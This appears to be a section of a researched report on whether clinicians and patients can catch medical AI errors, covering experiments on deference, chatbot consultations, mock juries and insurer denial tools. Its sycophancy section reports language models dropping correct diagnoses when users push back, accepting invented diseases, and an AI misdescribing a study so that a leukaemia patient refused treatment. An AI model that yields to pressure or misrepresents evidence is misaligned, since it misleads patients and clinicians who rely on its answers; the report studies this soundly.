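Researchers plant far more errors in these experiments than a good system would make. Half of the recommendations for one group in Pakistan were flawed, as were 12 of 40 suggestions in the mammogram experiment. Always following the advice would lead to many mistakes in these experiments, but it would work very well in a clinic whose system is right 98% of the time. The experiments show that clinicians are vulnerable to wrong advice, but not that following the advice is a bad policy. They also don't show how well clinicians would notice rare errors. Clinicians may check even less carefully after hundreds of correct recommendations in a row.

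A vignette also removes many of the ways clinicians discover mistakes. Participants can't examine the patient, repeat a test, ask a colleague or wait a few hours to see what happens. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities* (2026) compares vignette tests to licensing exams, which isolate complex reasoning from the rest of practice. On the other hand, participants don't have other patients waiting, and nobody can sue them for a wrong answer, so they don't feel the fear of liability that may influence real decisions.

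The answer used to score clinicians can itself be uncertain. Sivaraman and colleagues relied on a specialist panel's opinion about the best treatment because nobody could know which patients would have survived with different treatment. If the specialists shared a mistaken belief, physicians who also held it would have scored well.

Studies of real care avoid some of these problems but rarely measure how often clinicians catch errors. The Swedish trial is good evidence for using AI in screening, but it doesn't show how often radiologists caught the software's mistakes or overruled it when it was right.

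### Loss of skill

An hour-long experiment can't show how years of relying on AI affect clinicians. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Longreads' *If A.I. Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors For* (2025) reports that doctors who had used AI to detect polyps became significantly worse at finding them without it. The underlying 2025 study, by Budzyń and colleagues, covered several medical centres.

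The study was observational. The researchers did not randomly assign some doctors to use AI, so something else, such as the doctors' workload, may have changed at the same time. The study also leaves unclear whether the doctors had lost an ability or had become less attentive because they were used to relying on the AI. Regular practice might restore a lost ability. If the problem is attention, reminding doctors when the AI is off may help.

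Trainees may never acquire the skill. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that students who use language models as "answer engines" may not learn to produce their own list of possible diagnoses or revise it as new facts emerge. The review bases this warning mostly on opinion pieces and surveys. It also cites experimental evidence that structured help from a language model can improve immediate diagnostic performance. A student can therefore get better results while learning less, which makes the problem harder to notice.

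Emanuel and colleagues treat loss of skill as one more reason to expect AI alone to outperform doctors. While hospitals depend on doctors to catch the AI's errors, loss of skill is also a reason to make doctors practise without AI. In the override model, if a clinician is right 75% of the time and the system 90%, reviewing their disagreements helps only if it reverses the system's wrong outputs at more than three times the rate at which it reverses correct ones. The required ratio rises to almost 3.9 if the clinician's accuracy falls to 70%, and to nearly 14 if the system also improves to 97%.

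Reliance could also make clinicians and AI more likely to be wrong about the same patients. A trainee who learns to read mammograms by studying the areas the software marks may learn to overlook whatever the software overlooks. She would then agree with it more often, but her agreement would give her patients less reason to think the software was right.

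## Experiments: can lay people spot a wrong recommendation, and does questioning it help?

Patients have even less to check an AI's answer against than trainees do, and they increasingly get such answers directly by asking chatbots about their symptoms. The woman with the specks in her breast could paste her mammogram report into a chatbot. Whether that would help her depends partly on whether she can tell good advice from bad and whether questioning a doubtful answer gets her a better one.

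### Lay people judging moles

The most direct evidence comes from the skin disease study in which physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes two experiments, one with the public and one with doctors.

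In the public experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). Half showed melanomas. Everyone judged each photograph both with and without an AI's advice, and the researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about 10 of the 12.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four forms of advice. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence level. Others saw a heat map, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V. Some participants judged the photograph alone before seeing the advice, while others saw the advice first and then reconsidered with it hidden.

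A separate image-recognition model made a diagnosis from each photograph, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons supporting that diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong.

The lay participants were right 69.7% of the time without AI and 75.8% of the time with it. The table shows the change in their accuracy in percentage points.

| Form of advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
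|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

An explanation that helped people tell right advice from wrong would increase the gain and shrink the loss. Here, the forms of advice that produced a larger gain also produced a larger loss, and the loss was about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain for every form. The forms seem to have differed in how strongly they persuaded people, but hardly at all in how well they helped people judge whether the advice was right.

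The quality of the written explanations mattered surprisingly little. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations, and when the AI was right, lay people benefited about 12 points more from written explanations rated poor than from heat maps rated poor. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

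A lay person can see the feature an explanation cites without knowing how strongly it supports the diagnosis. In one of its errors, the AI classified a harmless but unusual-looking mole as a melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that one half did not match the other. A lay person can confirm from the photograph that the mole is uneven. But harmless moles can be uneven too, and someone who doesn't know how often that happens can't tell how much the unevenness should count as evidence of melanoma.

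Deferring to the AI still helped on average, because it was right five times out of six. Someone who copied every AI answer would have scored 83.3%, compared with the 75.8% that participants achieved by combining the advice with their own judgement. This is what the track-record argument predicts for novices. If the effects in the table stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, written explanations would help lay people on balance whenever the AI was right more than about 61% of the time.

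The average gain came mostly from ordinary moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. This implies a rise of only about one point on melanomas, so the AI mostly reduced false alarms and did little to help people recognise cancer.

Xu and colleagues also found that the people who deferred most had been less accurate without AI, at 65.8% compared with 72.5% for the rest. Their deference could be sensible, since less accurate people have more reason to defer. But part of the difference may come from how the researchers defined deference. They counted participants as deferential if they were correct only on photographs the AI also got right, which would include someone who ignored the AI and misjudged the two photographs it got wrong.

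Participants' confidence was a poor guide to when they should object. When the AI was wrong, written explanations weakened the link between their confidence and their accuracy.

The photographs also couldn't show the AI or the participants how a mole had changed over time, whereas a real patient may remember that hers has doubled in size since spring.

### Were the doctors more resistant?

The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. Each saw 12 photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. With its help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in about 33% of cases, up from 11.5%, and at least one of their diagnoses was correct in about 60%, up from 16.1%. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed.

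Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors. Xu told Columbia DBMI that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence. That is plausible, but the comparison between the two groups supports it only weakly.

Lay people chose between two answers and were right about 70% of the time on their own, so wrong advice could turn many correct answers into wrong ones. Physicians were right about one time in nine. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would be following bad advice, but her score would stay the same, so an unchanged score doesn't show that physicians caught the AI's errors.

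The physicians also made limited use of good advice. They put the correct diagnosis first in at most about 42% of the cases where the AI was right, and that figure assumes that all their correct first diagnoses came in those cases. Some of their resistance to wrong advice may therefore reflect a general reluctance to take advice.

Comparing the physicians with 320 medical students is more informative, because both groups did the same task. The students relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. This agrees with the mammogram experiments, in which less experienced readers were easier to mislead. Of the four forms of advice, written explanations improved physicians' performance the least, though the difference from a bare prediction could be due to chance. But the explanations brought physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, whereas they widened that gap for lay people when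 the AI was wrong.

### When the patient has to describe the problem

In the mole experiment, the AI already had the photograph it needed, but someone who consults a chatbot has to decide what to tell it and what to take from the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios. Participants had to identify a condition that could explain the problem and choose what to do about it. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked.

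When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better on either measure than the people who used other sources.

A lack of medical knowledge in the models can't explain most of this gap, because the same models did so well alone. Bean and colleagues attribute the problem to the interaction between user and model. A user may leave out the most important symptom because she doesn't know it matters, or the model may mention the right condition among several and the user may settle on another. Someone who can't evaluate medical advice will find it hard to prevent either failure.

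More recent models have more medical knowledge than those three, which may improve the advice on what to do, where the three models alone scored only 56.3%. It would help less with identifying conditions, where the three models already scored close to the maximum. To improve results there, a newer model would have to ask better questions or make its main conclusion harder to miss.

Bean and colleagues found that tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* suggests how much results with simulated patients can differ from those with real users. In that study, ordinary conversation with a simulated patient changed the diagnostic accuracy of six models by no more than 6 percentage points, while the gap with Bean and colleagues' real users was about 60 points. The models became much less accurate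 only when the simulated patients had cognitive biases.

### "Are you sure?"

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can tell it so, which she can't do with mammography software. The chatbot will usually respond and may change its answer, but a changed answer doesn't necessarily mean the challenge succeeded.

Samsel and colleagues appear to have tested the simplest challenge of this kind in *Too agreeable to be accurate?* (2026). According to a summary by Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026), the researchers had ten language models diagnose written cases, then asked "Are you sure?" without giving new clinical information. The models' combined accuracy fell because they changed more correct diagnoses to wrong ones than the reverse.

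The damage the question does depends heavily on the model. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), a more general test of the same question, one model went from 169 correct answers to 174, correcting seven mistakes and abandoning two correct answers. GPT-5.2 went from 133 correct answers to 67, so it must have abandoned at least 66. When the first model switched between a right and a wrong answer, a user could be fairly confident that the new answer was right, whereas with GPT-5.2 the new answer was more likely to be wrong. A user could not tell from a single conversation which kind of model she was talking to.

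Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the truth, can do serious harm when a patient uses a chatbot to contest a doctor's advice. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic leukaemia. In 2025 an AI wrongly convinced him that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make it worse. The AI cited a study but misdescribed it. Riley's son consulted two of the doctors who had written the study, and both contradicted the AI, but Riley still refused treatment. By the time he relented it was too late, and he died of the cancer. Riley could reject his oncologist's recommendation, but he had no good way to recognise that what looked like evidence for doing so was false.

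To measure this tendency, Manoranjan and colleagues had nine language models diagnose 1,391 written cases. Another model played the patient and pushed back three times without adding any symptoms or test results. Some simulated patients insisted on a particular disease, and others voiced only mild doubt.

Mild doubt from the patient changed the models' leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. With two exceptions, models changed it much less often when the patient asked a neutral follow-up question, so the length of the conversation doesn't explain the result. Across all patients who insisted on a particular wrong disease, the models adopted that diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations and moved to a third one in another 19.5%. The most persuasive patients claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had long dismissed, and models accepted their claim 43.0% of the time.

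Some models even accepted diseases that the researchers had made up. Gemma-3-27B did so in half of its conversations, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna and none for Claude Sonnet 5. Patients are especially likely to consult the last two because they are the free versions of widely used chatbots. Both were harder to push towards a named disease than most of the others, but each still lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on exam-style cases when the patient insisted on a wrong disease close to the right one.

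The models also dropped many diagnoses to which they had given the highest confidence rating. After mild doubt, MedGemma-27B dropped 26.7% of these diagnoses and Llama-3.1-8B dropped 93.5%.

*Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* found a smaller effect. Five leading models gave way in 7.1% of responses, with rates from 2.4% to 15.3% depending on the model. That study used 200 cases with a unanimous correct treatment at the start, whereas most of Manoranjan and colleagues' cases came from a collection so difficult that strong models often missed the diagnosis. Models may hold firm mainly when the answer is clear, which would make them most likely to give way in the uncertain cases where patients have most reason to ask.

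Some changes of this kind may be reasonable, since a system should give some weight to a competent clinician's disagreement. But it has no such reason to give weight to unsupported doubts from someone who diagnoses no better than chance, or to a belief in a disease that doesn't exist.

### Arguments from clinicians

Clinicians can give a model reasons as well as express doubts. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied the effect in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models at various settings, for a total of 21 versions. Each version first worked on a case alone, then received it again with a clinician's notes and an instruction to do its own analysis.

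Expert notes listed the correct diagnosis among other possibilities and made the models more likely to include it in their own lists, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Misleading notes left it out and made the models less likely to include it, by 5.4 points on average and 29.8 points for GPT-4o. Some of the gain from expert notes must have come from copying, since the notes contained the correct diagnosis.

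The misleading notes also proposed harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of those that independent experts had rated as potentially fatal, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%. The clinician would see these steps as part of the model's own analysis. A clinician who shares a mistaken diagnosis and gets it back may therefore think the model has independently confirmed it.

Lopez and colleagues then had simulated clinicians argue with the models. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis when the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model was right. A useful model would often change a wrong answer and rarely change a right one, but models that readily switched to the right diagnosis tended to switch readily to the wrong one too.

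The override model shows the effect of such a change. In its 300 disagreements, the clinician is right in 75 and the AI in 225, so the clinician has a 25% chance of being right before any argument. The last column of the table applies Lopez and colleagues' rates to those 300 cases.

| Model | Accepted a correct argument when wrong | Accepted a wrong argument when right | Chance the clinician is right if the model changes its answer |
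|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 26% |
| GPT-5, least reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 39% |
| GPT-5, most reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 59% |

GPT-4o accepted the arguments nearly every time, so a clinician can learn almost nothing from its agreement. If a hospital adopted GPT-4o's final diagnoses, the arguments would correct 75 diagnoses and make about 218 correct ones wrong. With GPT-5 at its highest level of reasoning, they would correct about 20 and make about 14 wrong. Of the three versions, only this one clears the three-to-one threshold for a helpful review, and it does so by rejecting most arguments, including nearly three-quarters of the correct ones.

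A changed answer is therefore not evidence that the user's objection was sound, unless the user knows that the model changes its answer much more readily when it is wrong. Likewise, an unchanged answer is not evidence that the objection was unsound. Qwen3's reasoning version accepted only 11.9% of correct arguments, so a clinician who failed to change its answer should not have concluded that she was mistaken.

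Most models would probably do better in practice than the table suggests, because the wrong arguments were designed to be hard to dismiss. Weaker alternatives were less persuasive in 20 of the 21 versions, which suggests that the models gave some weight to the merits. But GPT-4o accepted 78.5% of even the weakest alternatives.

Whether giving reasons made a wrong diagnosis more persuasive depended on the model. GPT-5 at its lowest level of reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the clinician gave reasons for the alternative and 16.5% of the time when the clinician merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a correct diagnosis less often with reasons (42.9%) than without (73.9%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that some models may examine stated reasons critically but treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement.

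The clinician's stated confidence also mattered. With an added statement that the clinician was not confident, three models listed the correct diagnosis despite misleading notes about as often as before, or more often, and they still benefited from expert notes. A clinician who is unsure and says so may therefore get a more independent answer than one who objects confidently.

These experiments do not test the kind of challenge that looked most promising earlier, in which the user supplies a relevant fact that the AI lacked. Both Manoranjan et al. and Lopez et al. deliberately kept the facts of each case fixed. If the woman with the specks tells a chatbot about her earlier benign biopsy and it becomes less worried, either the biopsy or her obvious hope for good news may have changed its answer. She could separate the two by opening a new conversation and including the biopsy from the start,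 without mentioning the earlier answer or her hopes. If the chatbot is just as reassuring then, her hopes are a less likely explanation, though she would still need her radiologist to judge how relevant a benign result from four years ago is to the specks she has now.

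## Why clinicians who doubt a recommendation may still follow it: mock juries, interviews and surveys

The radiologist who has to judge whether an old biopsy matters also has her own interests to consider. Suppose she decides that the patient's specks are the same harmless ones as four years ago and advises waiting despite the software's flag. Nobody is likely to notice if she is right, but if she is wrong, the patient may sue, and the patient's lawyer can show the court that the software marked the spot. A radiologist who foresees this may recommend a biopsy even though she believes the flag is a false alarm. This differs from automation bias, in which people accept wrong advice because they trust it.

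### How an AI flag changes a malpractice case

A doctor can make a serious mistake without being legally at fault. To win a malpractice case in the United States, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor fell short of the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would have done in the same circumstances. Each side usually calls expert witnesses to testify about what that standard required.

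If a radiologist working alone misses a tumour, the experts argue about whether a competent colleague would have seen it. If software marked the tumour and the radiologist dismissed the mark, they also argue about whether dismissing it was reasonable. That should depend heavily on how often the software's marks are wrong. In the earlier screening example, about seven in ten marks were false alarms, so a radiologist who wrongly dismisses a mark may still have acted reasonably.

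A jury can't easily see this, because it hears about only one flag, and that flag was correct. Of the women whose alerts German radiologists rejected, any who turn out to have had cancer might sue, but those without cancer would have no reason to.

Experts say few legal precedents show how AI might change malpractice liability in fields like radiology (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). Researchers have therefore tested the question on mock juries.

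### How mock jurors responded to a flag

A team led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University published the best-known experiment in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that 1,334 US adults considered malpractice cases against radiologists and were asked only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. In one case the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other a lung cancer in a patient who died.

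The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In the others the radiologist had used AI, which had either found the abnormality or missed it, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim give these results for the brain bleed:

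| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its error rate | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided against the radiologist when the AI had found the cancer, again more than when the AI had also missed it.

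When the radiologist contradicted an AI that was right, this raised the share of participants who blamed the radiologist for the missed bleed by about 17 percentage points, compared with using no AI. Agreeing with an AI that was wrong lowered that share by about 6 points, but this difference could easily be due to chance, since each version had fewer than 270 participants on average.

Part of the increase may be fair, because a radiologist who knows where to look and still sees nothing has arguably made a worse mistake than one who had to search the whole scan. But participants who knew the AI's error rate were more lenient towards a radiologist who had contradicted it. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and sympathise more with the radiologist once they learn otherwise.

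This explanation works less well for the radiologist who agreed with the AI, because participants who judged that radiologist already knew that the AI had missed the bleed. The researchers told them the AI's false omission rate, the share of its all-clears that are wrong. If that rate was low, participants may have concluded that a competent radiologist could reasonably rely on an all-clear, or that this bleed was unusually hard to see.

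Telling a jury an AI's error rate will not always help a doctor who rejected one of its flags. If the flags were right 95% of the time, jurors who knew that would think worse of the doctor's decision, and they would probably be right to.

### When the doctor's risk differs from the patient's

Fear of a lawsuit could lead to care that does not suit the patient. In the earlier biopsy example, a woman with a 10% threshold should wait if the software estimates a 5% probability of cancer.

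Her radiologist faces different harms. An unneeded biopsy does the radiologist very little harm, while a missed cancer that the software had flagged could bring a lawsuit. If the missed cancer would be 99 times as bad for the radiologist as the unneeded biopsy, the radiologist's threshold for recommending a biopsy is 1%. The radiologist may then recommend a biopsy that the patient, by her own values, should decline, even though both believe the 5% estimate.

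Doctors call this defensive medicine, which means ordering care to reduce their legal risk rather than because the patient needs it. Grayson Baird, a member of Bernstein's team, describes the incentive in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He adds that the patient then bears the anxiety and discomfort of the extra tests.

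The pressure to follow the AI is much weaker when it gives an all-clear, because a doctor who still suspects cancer can order another test at little legal risk. As the override model showed, hospitals might even want this pattern when a missed disease is much worse than a false alarm. But the doctor's legal risk, and so the pressure, is the same whether a patient dreads a biopsy or would happily have one.

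### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

Bernstein's team then tested whether changing the working routine could reduce the blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI system correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. Doctors gave the patient a clot-dissolving drug, and the missed bleed led to irreversible brain damage.

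Half of the participants considered a case in which the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others considered a case in which the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. In the first group, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the second.

The radiologist rejected the AI's finding in both versions of the experiment, so AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* can't be right that jurors penalised doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp an AI finding. Participants may have seen the first reading as evidence that the radiologist formed an independent opinion, or simply as a sign of extra care. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the second group's radiologist read the scan twice and did one of those readings without the AI.

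AuntMinnie also points out that 52.9% is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient when the radiologist used no AI. An independent first reading may therefore remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the software, though the two figures come from different experiments. That would be another reason to delay the software's answer, as Kempt and Nagel proposed and as the German screening programme did with its alerts.

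In both versions of the case, however, the radiologist missed the same bleed and the patient suffered the same injury. The experiment therefore shows that reading twice looks better to jurors, but not that it catches more bleeds. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice will take longer, and that each practice must weigh the delay against the legal risk.

### When the AI recommends unusual treatment

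In Bernstein's experiments, the AI reported something that was either on the scan or not. Treatment advice raises a different legal problem because an AI may recommend something most doctors would not do. A doctor who follows that advice departs from the usual treatment, so one might expect her to face more legal risk than a doctor who rejects it.

Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, published in 2021, that tested this. In a representative sample of 2,000 US adults, each person read one of four cases. In each case, the AI recommended standard or nonstandard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

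When the AI recommended standard care, physicians who accepted the advice faced less blame than those who rejected it, as expected, since rejecting it meant giving nonstandard care without the AI's support. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, rejecting it and giving standard care did not similarly reduce blame. Jurors may therefore be more tolerant of physicians who follow nonstandard AI advice than we would expect from the standard of care.

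This result only partly agrees with Bernstein's. In both experiments, accepting the AI's advice was fairly safe for the doctor. But Tobia and colleagues did not find that rejecting AI advice always increases blame. What the doctor did instead seems to matter. A doctor who rejects unusual advice can point to what her colleagues normally do, but the radiologist who dismissed a flag on a real bleed could point only to her own reading of the scan.

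All these participants read short accounts and gave individual opinions. Real jurors listen to experts on both sides, deliberate together and also decide whether the doctor's mistake caused the injury. Penn State says that most malpractice cases settle out of court and that the rest can take years, so there are few verdicts to compare with the experiments. The experiments may still influence settlements, which depend on what lawyers think a jury would do.

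The experiments also did not observe any doctors. They show that doctors have a reason to avoid disagreeing with AI, but not how often they act on it. The German radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts they saw, so fear of blame did not stop them from overriding the software. Overriding it may have been easier for them because they worked under a different legal system and knew that a second radiologist would read the same images.

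### Taking the blame for a system you cannot assess

Hospitals often require a clinician "in the loop" to approve what the AI recommends. This is supposed to protect patients, but it can also shield others involved from blame. In 2024 Tom Lawton and colleagues warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks", who absorb the blame for errors in systems they did not design and cannot examine.

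Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, regulators or the health systems that adopted the technology. The researchers argue that responsibility "unduly shifts" to the human operator because people see that person as being in control.

Contracts can have the same effect. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software's developer was not held liable, because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies which design, train and deploy AI systems are responsible for what those systems do, so the Alabama case may not be typical.

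Whether it is unfair to blame the clinician depends on what the clinician could have checked. The radiologist in Bernstein's cases had the scan and the training to read it. In a harder example from the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, an AI bases a plausible treatment recommendation on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. If the physician can't see what data the system used and approves the recommendation, she becomes responsible for an error she had no way to find.

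In October 2026 the AMA published a framework for AI that performs clinical functions. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it assigns accountability based on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The radiologist looking at the woman's specks has the authority to reject the flag, but she probably did not choose the software and may not know how often it is wrong about women with a previous biopsy. The developer could have measured that error rate, and the hospital could have asked for it before buying the software.

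The AMA went further on November 9, 2026, when its House of Delegates adopted a policy on liability. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the group will seek laws protecting physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation, as well as physicians who use a tool as intended when it harms a patient. Vendors would be liable for defective products, and hospitals, insurers or others that require physicians to use a particular tool would be responsible for the harmful errors that result. The AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

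The AMA represents doctors, whom these laws would protect, so its proposal deserves the same scrutiny as a vendor's claims. Protecting doctors who decline a recommendation would give them less incentive to follow advice they think is wrong. But if the law protected doctors whether they followed the AI or not, they would also have less legal reason to examine its advice carefully. Much would depend on the wording, since a law could protect the decision to disagree with an AI while still holding a radiologist responsible for reading the scan carelessly.

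The mock-jury results support the proposal on performance data more clearly. Jurors were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate, but a jury can learn that rate only if the developer has measured it and will release it.

### What clinicians say they would do

Interviews can show how clinicians think about blame. For *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024) interviewed eight obstetricians and five midwives in England. They asked about cardiotocography, which records a baby's heartbeat and the mother's contractions during labour. Staff use the trace to decide whether to intervene, for example with a caesarean section. An Oxford team was developing OxSys, an AI system that would combine these traces with other risk factors.

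One obstetrician called the field "probably the single most risk averse specialty", and participants said that fear of litigation contributed to this. Many thought that AI might make them more confident in their decisions but that the final responsibility should remain theirs. An obstetrician said that in court "you can't say, 'Oh the computer told me it's okay.'" The mock jury results partly support this, since half of the mock jurors still blamed a radiologist who had agreed with the AI. The obstetrician might do better in court if the jury also knew that the system's reassurances were rarely wrong.

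These clinicians also wanted to know what information the AI had used. Several wanted to enter facts about the patient, such as her temperature and the progress of labour, and get one risk score that took them into account. They hoped this would be quicker than interpreting the trace and then adding the other facts. It could also keep a doctor from counting a fever twice. One midwife doubted that technology could replace "noticing something slightly different about a person", which is the kind of evidence a system might lack.

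Dlugatch and colleagues concluded that the clinicians saw themselves as the epistemic authorities and wanted to evaluate the system's reliability on their own terms. But none of the 13 had used OxSys, so they were predicting how they would treat its advice. The interviews were also part of the project to develop OxSys, and people who distrusted AI may have been less willing to take part. The German medical students overwhelmingly thought that a physician's judgement should prevail over an accurate algorithm's, but endorsing that principle in a survey is easier than rejecting an alarm during a difficult labour, knowing that the system has recorded it.

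### What patients expect from the person in the loop

Patients want to be able to object themselves, but they also expect clinicians to protect them. *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Richardson, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports on 15 US focus groups held with 87 people in late 2019 and early 2020. Participants wanted to be able to dispute or correct AI recommendations they believed were wrong, and they were uncomfortable relying on a recommendation if they couldn't evaluate the reasons for it.

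Focus groups can show what concerns people have but not how common those concerns are. These participants were mostly white, nearly half had worked in healthcare or health science, and none reported that AI had affected their own care. The discussions also took place before most people had used a chatbot. More recent polling in KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* suggests that adults are more open to AI in health care if a human makes a final review, but it doesn't show whether patients would dispute AI's advice.

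Participants in Richardson and colleagues' study expected their doctors to provide "checks and balances" on AI. A doctor who approves a recommendation mainly to avoid blame does not provide that check, and the patient cannot easily find out why the doctor agreed. If the woman with the specks asks only whether her radiologist agrees with the software, the radiologist may say "yes" whether she is convinced or mainly wants to avoid blame. The woman would learn more by asking what the radiologist thought before the alert appeared and whether she would recommend a biopsy without it.

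Some participants had already found mistakes they were well placed to challenge. One said their medical records listed procedures they had never had, and worried that an AI would learn such errors as facts. Others worried about the AI's opinion determining who paid for care. One asked whether insurance would cover only "what the machine says it is", leaving no reason for further tests.

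## Real appeals: what happens when patients contest coverage decisions

Health insurers in the United States use software to help decide what care to pay for, and patients have a formal right to appeal these decisions. The appeals are the largest record of people contesting health decisions that may have involved AI. They also show how many people object when objecting takes effort, which the experiments could not measure.

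### From request to appeal

Insurers often require prior authorization, which means a doctor must ask the insurer to agree to pay before giving a treatment. The insurer checks whether the plan covers the treatment and whether this patient needs it. It may approve the request, refuse it or approve only part of it, such as 10 of 14 therapy sessions.

The best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Medicare Advantage plans had about 33 million members in 2024. KFF, a health policy research group, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that almost all members need prior authorization for some services.

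A Medicare Advantage member who receives a denial, or a doctor acting for her, first asks the insurer to reconsider. If the insurer upholds its decision, it must send the case to an independent reviewer. She can then go to an administrative law judge, a federal appeals council and finally a court, though some of these stages require a minimum sum in dispute. When an insurer decides to stop paying for care that has already begun, such as a stay in a nursing facility, the patient gets written notice and can ask an outside organisation for a faster review. Most private plans outside Medicare also offer an internal appeal followed by an external one.

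At each stage of a coverage appeal, someone other than the patient must look at the case again. The woman with the specks in her breast has no comparable right to a second look when she doubts the software's flag.

### nH Predict and the Lokken case

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for his care for nearly a year until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. In November 2023 his estate, as lead plaintiff, sued the insurer's parent company in a Minnesota federal court. The case is called *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*.

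The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool built by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with about six million others in a database to estimate how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off payment against the advice of patients' own doctors. AGG's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* quotes them as saying that the company knew the model had "a 90% error rate" and that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal.

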